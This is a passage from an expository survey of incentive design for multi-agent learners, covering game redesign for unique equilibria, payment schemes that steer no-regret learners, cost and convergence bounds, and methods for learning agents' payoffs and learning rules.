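Wu and colleagues let the designer choose both a target and a range for the value of the game, which is the first agent's average payoff in equilibrium. One reason to adjust the value is to make a game fair. In a simplified version of the finger game Morra, the only equilibrium has both agents play their first action 7/12 of the time, and the first agent loses 1/12 per round on average. Small changes to three of the four payoffs bring the value to zero without changing the equilibrium. An attacker could also use the method to favour one side, and Wu and colleagues expect a randomised target to look less suspicious to the victim.

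According to the theorem, when every payoff must lie between −b and b, a suitable set of payoffs exists if and only if both agents randomise over the same number of actions and the permitted range of values includes some number strictly between −b and b.

The equal numbers follow from the conditions for uniqueness. All the actions an agent uses must earn the same against the other's target strategy, or the agent would drop some of them. Each action it doesn't use must earn strictly less, which also excludes equilibria that bring in unused actions. No other mix of the same actions may keep the opponent indifferent. Wu and colleagues express this last condition by requiring a matrix built from the payoffs of the actions in use to be invertible, so that the equations for the probabilities have only one solution.

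Suppose the target has the first agent always play one action while the second splits its play evenly between two. The second agent's two actions must earn the same, or it would not use both. It could therefore shift its split slightly, say to 51% and 49%, without losing anything. If the first agent strictly prefers its action, a small enough shift won't change that preference, so the new mix is also an equilibrium. In general, the agent using more actions has more probabilities to choose than there are conditions to fix them, so it can vary its mix. Using equal numbers of actions doesn't guarantee uniqueness, since every joint behaviour is an equilibrium in a game where all payoffs are zero.

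The value is restricted for a similar reason. If the target has one action for each agent and gives the first agent the maximum payoff b, the second agent's other actions would have to be strictly worse for that agent. In a zero-sum game, those actions would have to give the first agent more than b, which isn't allowed.

Wu and colleagues demonstrate the method on a version of rock-paper-scissors with two extra actions, fire and water. Fire beats the three ordinary actions and loses to water, while water loses to the three ordinary actions. The game's only equilibrium is to play rock, paper and scissors 1/9 of the time each, and fire and water 1/3 of the time each. Wu and colleagues wanted an equilibrium that people would find simpler, in which each action is played 1/5 of the time. The table below shows the payoffs to the agent choosing the row, with the redesigned payoffs in brackets where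 they differ.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Fire | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Fire** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 (−3) |
| **Water** | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 (3) | 0 |

Against an opponent who plays each of the five actions equally often, fire in the original game wins three times for every loss and earns (3 − 1)/5 = 0.4 on average. Water earns −0.4, and the other three actions earn zero. Tripling both fire's loss to water and water's gain from it brings all five averages to zero, so neither player has a reason to prefer any action. This changes two payoffs by 2 each, for a total of 4. Replacing the game with rock-paper-scissors-Spock-lizard, an existing game with the same equilibrium, would have required changes totalling 8.

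If the designer has to finance the difference in every round, the payments continue after the agents reach the target. There, the agents play fire against water in 2 of every 25 rounds, and the payoff differs by 2 each time, so the designer pays an average of 0.16 per round. For a pure target, Wu and colleagues can often change only the payoffs away from the target, so the designer pays nothing once the agents reach it, as in Monderer and Tennenholtz's scheme.

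The smallest redesign that works is fairly easy to find. Wu and colleagues' algorithm first ignores the invertibility condition, which leaves a standard optimisation problem with linear constraints. It then adds a tiny random multiple of a generalised rock-paper-scissors game whose only equilibrium is the target, which makes the target the redesigned game's only equilibrium with probability 1. On a laptop, the algorithm took about ten seconds for games with 512 actions per agent. The theorem doesn't cover games with more agents or with interests that partly agree, as in Stag and Hare, and Wu and colleagues leave these for future work.

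### Games with many states

Wu and colleagues extend the theorem to zero-sum stochastic games with a fixed number of steps. For each state and step, they build a table that adds the immediate reward to the value of the remaining steps, and they require the target to be the table's only equilibrium. The two agents must therefore randomise over the same number of actions in each state, though this number can differ between states. If the game has H steps, the permitted values must overlap the range between −Hb and Hb.

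Raffensperger's method isn't limited to zero-sum games, but it works only if a suitable reward function exists. It combines techniques for designing a single agent's rewards in a changing environment with techniques for games written as one table, and he proves that it is correct.

A designer who writes the whole reward can make a target the only stable outcome if the target names one action for each agent in each state. The designer gives each agent 1 for doing its part and 0 for anything else. An agent that does its part then receives the maximum reward at every step, so it never gains by accepting less now to reach a better state later. Targets that depend on the order of events are harder. If two agents share a channel, a reward for exactly one of them transmitting is the same whether they take turns or one of them transmits every time. To single out turn-taking, the reward must depend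 on who transmitted last, so either the state of the game or the reward scheme has to record it.

Najib and Perelli put this memory in the payment scheme. Their reward machine has finitely many internal states, which it updates as the game is played, and its payments depend on both its own state and the game's. In their example, the designer wants a robot to keep carrying goods from one place to another through the left corridor and avoid the right one, which is under maintenance. The robot is indifferent between all routes. The designer gains 2 from each delivery and 1 from each use of the left corridor, and can pay at most 1 at each step. The machine pays the robot 1 when it arrives at the destination from the left corridor. The robot's best plan is then to repeat the three-step circuit through that corridor, which leaves the designer with an average of (1 + 2 − 1)/3 = 2/3 per step.

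A scheme without memory can't do as well here. If it rewards every arrival at the destination, the robot earns just as much by using the right corridor, and the designer may be left with only 1/3 per step. If it rewards only entering the left corridor, the robot goes back and forth between the corridor and the start without delivering anything. Rewarding both the corridor and the arrival produces the intended circuit, but it requires twice as much reward and again leaves the designer with 1/3 per step.

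### How hard is it to find the right incentives?

For a single pure target in a game written as a table, the designer can look up what each agent could gain by deviating, without any search. The work grows with the size of the table, which is a problem when there are many agents. Designers would often accept any of several outcomes, and this can require much less added reward. In rock-paper-scissors with a fourth action, forfeit, that always has a payoff of −2, making any one pair of the three ordinary actions dominant requires 2 per round in added reward. Preventing forfeits requires none, because forfeiting is already dominated.

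Chen, Haydn and colleagues (2022) prove in *Game Implementation* that finding the cheapest scheme for a set of acceptable outcomes is NP-hard in general, which means it is at least as hard as a large family of search problems for which nobody knows a fast general algorithm. This holds even with two agents and a budget of zero. The hard part is choosing which acceptable action should dominate each unwanted one. Monderer and Tennenholtz had claimed a similar result, but their proof contained an error. They also gave a fast algorithm for a variant in which every acceptable action must remain undominated, but later work showed that the algorithm could produce schemes that cost more than necessary. Chen and colleagues prove that this variant is NP-hard too.

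The original problem also remains hard when each agent has only two actions and payoffs that depend on just three other agents. For the variant, Chen and colleagues have an efficient algorithm that works for a large class of games when there are few agents and few actions. A designer can also avoid the search by picking one acceptable outcome and implementing it, but may pay more than necessary.

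Dynamic incentives are also hard to design. Najib and Perelli ask whether any reward machine within the budget can raise the designer's long-run average payoff by more than a given amount. Each version of their problem, weak or strong, is NP-hard or coNP-hard (the second class concerns proving that no solution exists), but an algorithm could solve either in polynomial time if it could use a solver for NP problems. By these measures, designing for the worst equilibrium is not much harder than designing for the best. The best possible payoff may require infinite memory, so they look for a finite machine whose payoff is as close to it as the designer likes.

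### Whether learners reach the only equilibrium

No-regret learners don't have to approach a Nash equilibrium, even if the game has only one. Two agents that cycle through rock, paper and scissors together tie every round and earn zero. Either would also have earned zero overall by playing any single action throughout, so neither has any regret. Their joint play is a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern from which no agent would gain by switching to one fixed action for the whole period. Low regret guarantees only that joint play approaches some coarse correlated equilibrium, and a game with a single Nash equilibrium can have many.

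If every agent has a strictly dominant action, only one such pattern is possible, because an agent that keeps playing anything else builds up regret. This is why Zhang and colleagues add the bonus α to a scheme that would otherwise make no payments at the target. The redesigned five-action game has no strictly dominant actions, and learners that follow the replicator dynamics will keep circling the equal mix of all five actions unless they start there, as they do in ordinary rock-paper-scissors.

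## How much must the designer pay, and for how long?

The bonus α brings no-regret learners to the target by making each agent's part in it strictly dominant, but the designer pays it in every round, even when everyone complies. Zhang and colleagues work out how small the bonus can be and how long the agents may take to settle. The agents play the same game for T rounds, with payoffs between 0 and 1. Before each round, the designer sets a payment between 0 and a cap P for each agent and outcome. The designer knows the game and a limit R(T) on each agent's regret over the T rounds, but not how the agents learn. Regret is calculated with the payments included, then divided by P + 1, the most an agent could earn in a round.

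Steering succeeds if the average payment per round to each agent and the directness gap both shrink to zero as T grows. The directness gap is the sum, over all outcomes, of the absolute difference between how often the outcome occurs and how often it would occur under the target. If the target is a single joint action and the agents play it in 90% of rounds, its frequency is 0.1 too low and the combined frequency of the other outcomes is 0.1 too high, so the gap is 0.2. For such targets, the gap is always twice the share of rounds spent off target.

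The average payment per round can approach zero even if the total keeps growing. If a designer has paid 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, the total has grown tenfold, but the average has fallen from 0.01 to 0.001.

### Why no fixed budget is enough

Zhang and colleagues prove that, in general, the designer can't move the agents to the target by spending a fixed sum B and then stopping, though that would be better still. Their proof uses a game with two agents and two actions. The table shows what an agent earns.

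| An agent's own choice | Other agent plays A | Other agent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |

The designer wants both agents to play action B. For the first B² rounds, where B is the designer's budget, the agents in the proof play any equilibrium of the game with that round's payments included. After that, they both play action A whenever doing so is an equilibrium. Switching to action B alone lowers an agent's own payoff from 0.5 to 0, so both playing A stops being an equilibrium only if the designer offers some agent more than 0.5 to switch. In such a round, that agent switches and collects the payment. Each of these rounds costs the designer more than 0.5, so a budget of B covers fewer than 2B of them.

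These agents are no-regret learners. When they play an equilibrium, neither could have done better by switching, and in each of the other rounds an agent's regret is at most 1, so its total regret is at most 2B. The proof assumes a regret limit of 2√T, which exceeds 2B once T exceeds B², so the agents can begin to resist after B² rounds. They play the worse equilibrium in all but at most 2B + B² rounds. With a budget of 100, there are at most 10,200 exceptions, so over a million rounds they play A together about 99% of the time.

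The proof rules out a guarantee that covers every no-regret learner, but many learners don't need endless payments. In Stag and Hare, for example, if the agents shift toward the better action, the designer can stop paying them once both are above the threshold.

### What the bonus costs

In games written as a table, the designer pays an agent α for playing its part in the target, plus 1 if any other agent deviates from the target. The game's own payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so playing its part is better for the agent than any other action by at least α, whatever the others do.

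Let δᵢ be the share of rounds in which agent i doesn't play its part. Always playing its part would have earned it at least αδᵢ more per round, so αδᵢ can't exceed its average regret. No payment is above 2, so an agent earns at most 3 in a round, and its average regret is at most 3R(T)/T. The theorem uses 4R(T)/T, which leaves some slack. With n agents and ε = 4nR(T)/T, adding up the agents' shares gives

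δ₁ + … + δₙ ≤ ε/α.

The group misses the target only when at least one agent leaves its part, so the directness gap is at most 2ε/α. An agent receives at most α in every round, plus 1 in rounds when another agent leaves its part, so its average payment is at most α + ε/α. With a larger α, the agents stay on target more of the time, but the designer pays more when they comply. Setting α = √ε limits both the gap and the average payment to 2√ε.

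For two agents whose regret grows like √T, ε is 8/√T, which gives these limits:

| Rounds | Bonus α | Share of rounds off target | Average payment to each agent | Total payment to each agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.28 | 28% | 0.57 | 5,700 |
| 1 million | 0.089 | 8.9% | 0.18 | 179,000 |
| 100 million | 0.028 | 2.8% | 0.057 | 5.7 million |

Over T rounds, the average payment shrinks like T^(−1/4) and the total grows like T^(3/4), so playing 10,000 times as many rounds reduces the average only tenfold and raises the total a thousandfold. After 10,000 rounds, a designer may still be paying each agent more than half of the highest payoff in the game.

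These are worst-case figures. The bonus is expensive because it has to make agents lose something by leaving the target, and the designer pays much less if the game already does that. In Stag and Hare, suppose the designer pays 1 to an agent that hunts stag alone and pays no bonus. Stag then earns 1 whatever the other agent does, and Hare earns 0.5, so each round of Hare adds at least 0.5 to an agent's regret. With payments capped at 1, regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 2 × 100 = 200, so each agent plays Hare in at most 400 rounds. The designer pays an agent only when the other plays Hare, so each agent receives at most 400 in total, or 0.04 per round instead of 0.57. This total grows like √T.

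### Games with several moves

When agents move in sequence, the result depends on what the designer can see. If the designer sees each agent's whole strategy, including what it would have done in situations that never came up, a similar rule works. Each agent receives a small bonus for complying, plus the difference between what its strategy would have earned if everyone else had complied and what it actually earned. An additional amount that the agent can't influence keeps the payment from being negative. The agent therefore learns as though the others were already complying, in which case complying is its best choice. No payment exceeds 3, and the average payment and the gap again shrink like T^(−1/4), though the bounds on both also grow with the number of ways the game can end.

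Zhang and colleagues prove that when the designer sees only the agents' moves, as is usually the case, no constant cap on payments works in every game. Their example is a stag hunt with n agents, each of which makes a single choice between Stag and Hare without knowing which of the following situations it is in. A random draw has n + 1 equally likely results. In each of the first n, a different agent acts alone and earns 0.5 from Hare or nothing from Stag. In the last, the agents hunt as a group, with a randomly chosen agent moving first and the others following in a fixed order. If any agent plays Hare, the hunt ends and everyone gets nothing. If all of them play Stag, each earns 1.

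On average, an agent earns 1/(n + 1) if everyone plays Stag, and half as much from playing Hare, whatever the others do. Everyone playing Stag is the best equilibrium, but everyone playing Hare is an equilibrium too.

Suppose everyone plays Hare. To get an agent to switch to Stag, the designer must make up for the 0.5 that the agent loses when it acts alone. Paying it 0.5 for playing Stag in those rounds would do this, but the payments would continue at the same rate forever, because the agent will act alone just as often after everyone has switched to Stag.

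While the others play Hare, the only other time the designer can see the agent choose Stag is when the agent starts a group hunt and the next agent ends it. A payment for this outcome would stop once everyone hunted. However, an agent starts a group hunt only 1/n as often as it acts alone, so the payment would have to be n/2 instead of 0.5. With 40 agents it would be 20, and a large enough group would need more than any fixed cap allows. Learners that play Hare together whenever that is an equilibrium, and some other equilibrium otherwise, have zero regret. Against them, a designer with a fixed cap must either accept a worse outcome or keep paying.

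The designer can get around this by letting the cap grow with T. If the designer sees no one leave the target, each agent receives α. Otherwise, each agent that complied receives a much larger payment P. Two agents are then unlikely to leave together, because when one leaves, the others earn P for complying. An agent considering leaving therefore faces others who almost always comply, as they would in equilibrium, and α is enough to make it comply too. With regret of √T, α shrinks like T^(−1/8) and P grows like T^(1/8). The directness gap still shrinks like T^(−1/4), but the average payment shrinks only like T^(−1/8), so reducing the average payment tenfold takes 100 million times as many rounds.

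The theorem also requires T to be large enough that α is at most 1. Since α is 4√Z × (R(T)/T)^(1/4), where Z is the number of ways the game can end, T must be at least 65,536 × Z⁴. A game with just ten endings needs 655 million rounds. Even then, P is 80, and the limit on the average payment is 2, twice the highest payoff in the game. Zhang and colleagues did not try to minimize such factors and expect they can be improved.

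### Why a randomised target requires advice

These rules apply to targets in which no agent randomises. Zhang and colleagues prove that a randomised target can require recommendations, using a game in which two agents each choose A or B. Each agent earns 1 if they match and −1 if they don't. In one equilibrium, each agent chooses A or B with equal probability and earns zero on average. A designer might want this equilibrium if matches hurt somebody else, such as a bystander who loses 10 each time.

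Suppose the learners play an equilibrium of each round's game, with payments included, and randomise only if every equilibrium requires it. Without payments, they always match. To make a mismatch an equilibrium, the designer must pay each agent at least 2 for it, since either could gain that much by switching. To make them randomise, the designer must remove every equilibrium without randomisation, which means promising one of the agents more than 2 for each of the two mismatches. Every mismatch then costs the designer more than 2, so the designer can't produce mismatches half the time without continuing to pay.

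To remove the difficulty, the designer tosses a coin for each agent and privately recommends A or B. Each agent then only has to follow its recommendation, so it does not need to randomise, and the earlier payment rules apply to the enlarged game that includes the advice. Zhang and colleagues extend this to every Bayes-correlated equilibrium, meaning any joint behaviour that the designer can recommend without giving an agent a reason to disobey. The enlarged game can have up to the cube of the original number of endings, which raises the limits, but they still shrink with T at the same rates.

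The designer can work out the best target during play by using a no-regret algorithm to choose the recommendations. The algorithm's reward is the designer's objective, scaled down, minus whatever the agents would gain by disobeying. This avoids solving a large game in advance, and it works even if the agents have fewer options than the designer supposes. Convergence is slower, as the table shows for regret of √T.

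| Type of game and target | What the designer sees | Largest payment | Average payment | Directness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One move, known target | Actions | Constant | T^(−1/4) | T^(−1/4) |
| Several moves, known target | Whole strategies | Constant | T^(−1/4) | T^(−1/4) |
| Several moves, known target | Moves played | Grows like T^(1/8) | T^(−1/8) | T^(−1/4) |
| Several moves, target found during play | Whole strategies | Constant | T^(−1/6) | T^(−1/6) |

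Zhang and colleagues left open whether a designer who sees only the moves played can find the target during play in games with several moves. Yorulmaz and Başar later gave a method for doing this even when the designer doesn't know the agents' payoffs, but it requires a stronger assumption about how the agents learn.

### Steering in simulated games

Zhang and colleagues tested the rule for designers who see only the moves played. They used four games: three-player poker with a tiny deck, a game where a smuggler bribes a sheriff, Battleship on two-by-two grids, and a game where two drivers compete for passengers. The agents learned with CFR+, a fast no-regret algorithm for games with several moves. The experimenters computed the best equilibrium beforehand, made no payments in the first ten rounds, and tried four maximum payments, each double the last.

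The agents moved to the best equilibrium in all four games. Larger maximum payments got them there faster but cost more. The experimenters did not use the theorem's values for α and P, which they describe as very extreme. They kept P constant and adjusted α based on the agents' distance from the target. In most cases, a P of 8 or less brought the agents exactly to the equilibrium in a finite number of rounds.

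Another experiment used a two-agent stag hunt with agents that learned by multiplicative weights. Without payments, the agents reached the worse equilibrium from three of the four starting points shown. Payments that vanished over time brought them to the better one. So ordinary learners can be much easier to steer than the worst case. But CFR+ uses information about what other actions would have earned, which many independent learners don't have.

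### Targets that are not equilibria

These results all concern equilibria. For any other target, such as mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a designer who can only add payments has to keep paying. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues, 2025) shows that the designer can't always avoid these payments by giving the agents information. In the paper's game, two agents each decide whether to invest in a project that may be good or bad. Only the designer knows which it is, and can send the agents a public signal. An agent earns nothing if it doesn't invest and z if it invests alone. If both invest, each earns z plus an amount that is positive for a good project and negative for a bad one.

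Suppose z is 0.2, good and bad projects are equally likely, and a good project adds 0.2 while a bad one subtracts 1. If both agents always invest, each earns 0.4 from a good project and −0.8 from a bad one, an average of −0.2. They would earn 0 by not investing. However much the designer's signals reveal about the project, the agents' average over all the signals would still be −0.2, so after at least one signal they would do better not to invest. To keep both agents investing, the designer must therefore pay each at least 0.2 per round on average, for as long as the game lasts.

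Yorulmaz and colleagues propose a constant payment large enough to make investing worthwhile even when the project is bad, which in this example means more than 0.8. This is more than necessary for agents that can't tell good projects from bad ones. They respond to the average payoff, so a payment slightly above 0.2 would make investing dominant for them.

A designer who can also fine the agents doesn't have to keep paying. *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing* (Ma, Wu and Zhu, 2021) lets the designer raise or lower payoffs within the game's normal range. The cost is the size of the change to the payoffs for the joint action the agents play. The target can be any joint action, even one that isn't an equilibrium. The designer changes the payoffs for other joint actions until each agent's part in the target is strictly dominant. The payoffs at the target stay the same, so the designer pays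 nothing once the agents play it.

In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each prisoner loses 2 if both stay silent and 4 if both confess. If only one confesses, that prisoner loses 1 and the silent one loses 5. The redesigned game raises the lone confessor's loss to 2.5 and cuts the silent prisoner's to 1.5. Staying silent is now better whether the other prisoner stays silent (a loss of 2 rather than 2.5) or confesses (1.5 rather than 4). With payments alone, the designer would have to pay each prisoner 1 in every round.

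Ma and colleagues simulated this game and three others with EXP3.P, a no-regret algorithm that learns only from the agent's own rewards. In the volunteer's dilemma, they wanted all three agents to volunteer, though each would rather have another do it. In the grazing game, two farmers would each graze 12 sheep in equilibrium, and the target was 10 each. In rock-paper-scissors, the target was for one agent to always play rock and the other to always play paper. The table gives the share of rounds on target, with the average cost per round in brackets.

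| Game | 10,000 rounds | 100,000 rounds | 1 million rounds | 10 million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 85% (0.71) | 94% (0.28) | 98% (0.09) | 99% (0.03) |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 60% (0.98) | 82% (0.44) | 94% (0.15) | 98% (0.05) |
| Grazing | 41% (9.4) | 77% (4.2) | 92% (1.4) | 98% (0.5) |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 34% (1.7) | 60% (1.2) | 76% (0.73) | 88% (0.40) |

In the first three games the total cost grows like √T, as it did in Stag and Hare without the bonus. Rock-paper-scissors is harder because the target already gives the agent playing rock the lowest payoff allowed, so the designer can't make that agent's other actions worse than rock. The designer starts by raising that agent's payoff at the target and gradually lowers it to normal, always keeping rock slightly better than the alternatives. This margin has to shrink slowly enough to outweigh the agents' regret.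 At best, the total cost grows like T^(3/4), the same rate as with Zhang and colleagues' bonus, and for a similar reason, which is that the designer has to pay for the margin at the target itself.

Ma and colleagues note that an attacker could use the same method to push agents into a joint action that harms them. In rock-paper-scissors, a version that used only the game's ordinary payoffs for winning and losing worked almost as well and would be harder for the agents to detect.

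### What the no-regret assumption covers

Low regret is a weak condition that agents can meet while following a prearranged plan. *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* (2026) proves that for every correlated equilibrium of a market with two sellers, there are no-regret learners that converge to it. The learners follow a plan in which each combination of prices occurs as often as the equilibrium requires. If either departs from the plan, the other keeps its own regret low by switching to a standard no-regret algorithm for the rest of the game.

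The impossibility results are weaker evidence about ordinary learners, because their proofs rely on agents that inspect the payments before each round and coordinate on the worst response that low regret permits. The experiments with constant caps are consistent with this. The positive results about steering are stronger than they may seem, because they cover even such agents.

But some common learners don't satisfy the assumption. A Q-learner that chooses at random in 10% of rounds never stops making mistakes, so its average regret doesn't vanish. In Stag and Hare with a payment of 1 for hunting stag alone, two such agents would each still play Hare in about 5% of rounds after learning that Stag is better. Steering works fairly well in this case, but the designer would have to pay each agent almost 0.05 per round indefinitely.

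### Long-run averages over short periods

How long 10,000 rounds take depends on the application. At one round per second, they take less than three hours, and 100 million rounds take about three years. At one round per day, 10,000 rounds take 27 years, and the game would have to stay the same throughout. A designer who must choose α in advance also has to know roughly how many rounds there will be.

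The limits also don't determine when the agents will leave the target. With two agents and 10,000 rounds, the limits allow about 2,800 rounds off target, which could all come in one stretch. This may be harmless if the designer cares about average traffic over a year, but not if the agents have to behave well during a particular emergency.

Progress can be slow in practice, not just in the bounds that loose proofs give. Over 10,000 rounds of Ma and colleagues' grazing game, the farmers were on target only 41% of the time, and the average cost of 9.4 per round was about 15% of what they would earn together at the target. Each farmer had 16 actions and saw only their own rewards, so they had to try many actions to find out which were worth taking.

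For emergencies such as disasters and financial crises, Yorulmaz and colleagues add one round of signalling before the repeated game so that agents start closer to the target. In their formula for two actions, starting with a 99% rather than a 50% probability of the right action lowers the limit on regret that holds with 95% probability by about 41%. The agents then need about 65% fewer rounds to reach a given accuracy, but the limit still shrinks with T at the same rate. In simulations averaged over 50 runs, these agents stayed closer to the target than agents that started at random. However, the method assumes that agents can understand the designer's signalling policy and work out their best joint response to it, which independent learners generally can't do.

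## What if the designer does not know what the agents want or how they learn?

To offset an agent's gain from leaving the target, a designer has to know the size of that gain. Most of the payment schemes so far assume the designer knows this, but firms that own agents have little reason to disclose their goals to an outsider. The designer may also not know the agents' learning rules, which determine how fast a payment changes behaviour.

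It is hard to tell from agents' behavior alone whether an incentive failed because of what they want or how they learn. Suppose a pair in Stag and Hare always plays Hare, and the designer offers each agent 0.3 for playing Stag. After twenty rounds, both still play Hare. They may lose more than 0.3 by playing Stag, in which case the designer should offer more, or they may learn slowly, in which case it should wait. Researchers usually assume that either the agents' preferences or their learning rule is known, and study the other.

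### Why raising the payment until the agent switches can fail

*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies a designer who knows which actions each agent has, but knows only that the agents' payoffs in the game (their utilities) lie between 0 and 1. The agents can use any no-regret algorithm and may not know their own utilities at first. The designer watches them play and can pay them.

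Suppose a single agent chooses between two actions, A and B, and prefers A. The designer can try different payments for B and look for the one at which the agent is about to switch. That payment should equal the difference in utility between the two actions.

This works if the agent responds only to current payoffs, but many no-regret learners respond to running totals. Suppose A is worth 0.5 more than B, and the designer pays nothing for the first 100 rounds. A's total is then 50 higher. If the designer now offers 0.75 for B, B earns 0.25 more per round but needs 200 rounds to catch up. A designer who gives up after 100 rounds will wrongly conclude that the difference is more than 0.75. The agent has no regret at that point, since it would have earned less by playing B throughout.

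An agent can also have negative regret, meaning it has done better than it would have by always playing any one action. Suppose the payments make action A better by 0.5 for 100 rounds and then action B better by 0.5 for another 100, and the agent switches at the right moment. It is now 50 ahead of both "always A" and "always B". It could play the worse action for the next 100 rounds, losing 0.5 each time, and still end with no regret, so the designer could learn nothing about its utilities from its behaviour in those rounds.

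### A contest that reveals the payoffs

Zhang, Chen and colleagues solve the problem by having the designer play a zero-sum game against the agent. The agent tries to increase the sum of its utility and payment, and the designer tries to reduce that sum. The designer's payments must lie between 0 and 2 and average 1 across the agent's actions. After each round, the designer shifts a little of the payment from the actions the agent just played to the others, which it can do without knowing the agent's utilities.

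Suppose A is worth 0.8 to the agent and B is worth 0.2. If both payments start at 1, the agent prefers A, so the payment for A falls and the payment for B rises. The agent is indifferent when they reach 0.7 and 1.3, because both actions then earn 1.5. The payments differ by 0.6, as the utilities do, but in the opposite direction. In general, the average payment for each action converges to a constant minus its utility. The designer can therefore find the utilities, up to a constant, by reversing the sign of the average payments.

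The payments may keep fluctuating from round to round, but their average must converge. If the average payments left one action earning more than the rest, the agent would regret not having played it throughout. The agent's regret also can't fall far below zero. The designer uses a no-regret algorithm too, which keeps its own regret small, and in a zero-sum game the two players' regrets can't add up to less than zero.

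For an agent with m actions and regret of at most C√T, learning the utilities to within ε takes on the order of

(m³ + C²m²)/ε²

rounds. Halving the error therefore takes four times as long.

The problem is harder with several agents, because each agent's utilities depend on what the others do. The designer studies one agent at a time, using private signals to tell the others which actions to play and paying them 2 for obeying. The designer repeats this for every combination of the others' actions. The signals also separate the agents' past from the current experiment, provided that each agent has low regret for each signal considered separately. Using a new signal for every new payment would make the simple search work too, but it would take more rounds. It is not known whether payments alone are enough with several agents.

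The number of rounds is polynomial in M, the number of joint actions, and again grows like 1/ε². In general, no method can avoid a long experiment. Ten agents with five actions each have almost 100 million payoffs between them, and a round in which the designer sees one joint action provides at most about 23 bits of information, so even a rough estimate of an arbitrary game of this size would take millions of rounds.

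The smallest possible total payment also grows linearly with the number of rounds. In the example with two actions, the agent ends up playing each about half the time, so the designer pays about 1 per round, which is more than either action is worth to the agent.

### Why the designer can learn only differences

Suppose each agent in Stag and Hare received an extra 1 whenever the other agent played Hare. An agent can't affect this bonus through its own choice, so its regret and behaviour would stay the same. But each agent would now get 1.5 when both play Hare, and still only 1 when both play Stag.

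A designer that learns only from behaviour can't distinguish this game from the original. It can find out how to steer the agents to either outcome, but not which outcome is better for them. Payoff differences are enough for a designer with its own goal, because the two games have the same equilibria and require the same payments.

### The most a designer can gain

A designer who doesn't know the game can't choose a target in advance. Zhang, Chen and colleagues instead give the designer its own utility for each joint action, minus the payments it makes. The designer can recommend actions and promise payments, as long as no agent gains by disobeying. F* is the designer's value under the best such arrangement.

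The designer may keep paying forever if the result is worth the payments. In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, sustaining mutual cooperation costs 2 per round. If the designer values mutual cooperation at 5 and everything else at 0, F* is 3. If it values mutual cooperation at only 1, it does best to pay nothing and let the agents defect, and F* is 0.

In every game, there are no-regret learners against which the designer can't do better than F* plus an amount that shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, even if the designer knows the game exactly. A designer who starts without that knowledge can get within a multiple of T^(−1/4) of F* by learning the utilities to within ε, computing the best arrangement, and adding slightly more than 2ε to each payment to cover errors. The average payment shrinks at the same rate in one-move games with known utilities. The upper limit is for worst-case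 learners. Zhang, Chen and colleagues cite related work without payments in which a leader could beat the corresponding limit when facing a particular type of no-regret algorithm.

In the later method by Yorulmaz and Başar, the designer starts steering before it has finished learning and updates its recommendations as its estimates improve. The average payment and the distance from the best outcome shrink to zero, but the largest permitted payment grows. For two agents and a million rounds, their formulas set the bonus for obeying at about 0.18 and the largest payment at about 90.

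### When the learning rule is unknown

Huang and colleagues assume that the designer knows the game but not how the agents learn. They study Markovian agents, whose next policy depends only on their current policy and current rewards:

π(t+1) ~ f(π(t), r + u(t)).

Here π(t) is the agents' joint policy at step t, u(t) is the designer's payment, and f is the learning rule, which may involve chance. Past payments matter only through their effect on the current policy, so the designer has no running totals to offset. The replicator dynamics are one example of such a rule.

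The designer has a list of candidate rules that includes the true one. It can simulate each candidate as often as it likes, but it gets only one run with the real agents and can't reset them. The best payment at each step depends on the whole history of the run, because the agents' earlier responses are evidence about their rule. Before that run, the designer trains a steering strategy on the simulators. Training rewards the strategy for reaching the goal and penalises it for the payments it makes, with the score averaged over the candidates. If the list is short, the strategy needs as input only the agents' current policy and the current probability of each candidate.

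In one experiment, two agents played a stag hunt and learned at a rate that varied randomly around either 0.7 or 1.0, but the designer didn't know which. Success meant finishing within 0.01 of the goal after 500 steps, and the results are averages over 25 starting points.

| Steering strategy | Success at rate 0.7 | Cost at rate 0.7 | Success at rate 1.0 | Cost at rate 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
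| Assumes 0.7 | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Assumes 1.0 | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Infers the rate during the run | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

Steering was 46% more expensive when the designer wrongly assumed that the agents learn slowly, and it failed most of the time when the designer wrongly assumed that they learn fast. Inferring the agents' learning rate mostly avoided both problems.

When there are many candidate rules, the designer first tries to identify the right one and then steers as if the identification were correct. Huang and colleagues tested this with ten agents, each one of three types, which gives 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible groups. Some agents could be "avaricious", meaning they learned more slowly once payments passed a threshold. This can earn them more, because the designer has to keep paying for longer.

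An avaricious agent behaves like any other agent when payments are below its threshold, so a small test payment can't reveal it. Probing designed to tell the types apart identified them almost perfectly in 30 steps, while random probing took more than 300. The designer then came almost as close to the goal, at a similar cost, as one who had known the types from the start. In theory, if some payment always makes the candidates' responses clearly different, the number of probing steps grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. At a 5% risk of misidentification, going from two candidates to 59,049 raises the bound on probing steps less than fourfold.

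### Estimating the dynamics from a few observations

*Learning and steering game dynamics towards desirable outcomes* describes a method that needs no list of candidates. The designer makes small random payments, records how the agents' probabilities change, and fits a polynomial to these changes. The designer has only a handful of observations, which would normally be too few, so the method allows only polynomials under which the probabilities stay between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and each agent moves toward actions that currently earn it more.

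The designer then uses the fitted model to plan a sequence of payments that brings the agents close to the target without being large or abrupt. The designer makes only the first payment, observes the agents again, and replans. Engineers call this model predictive control.

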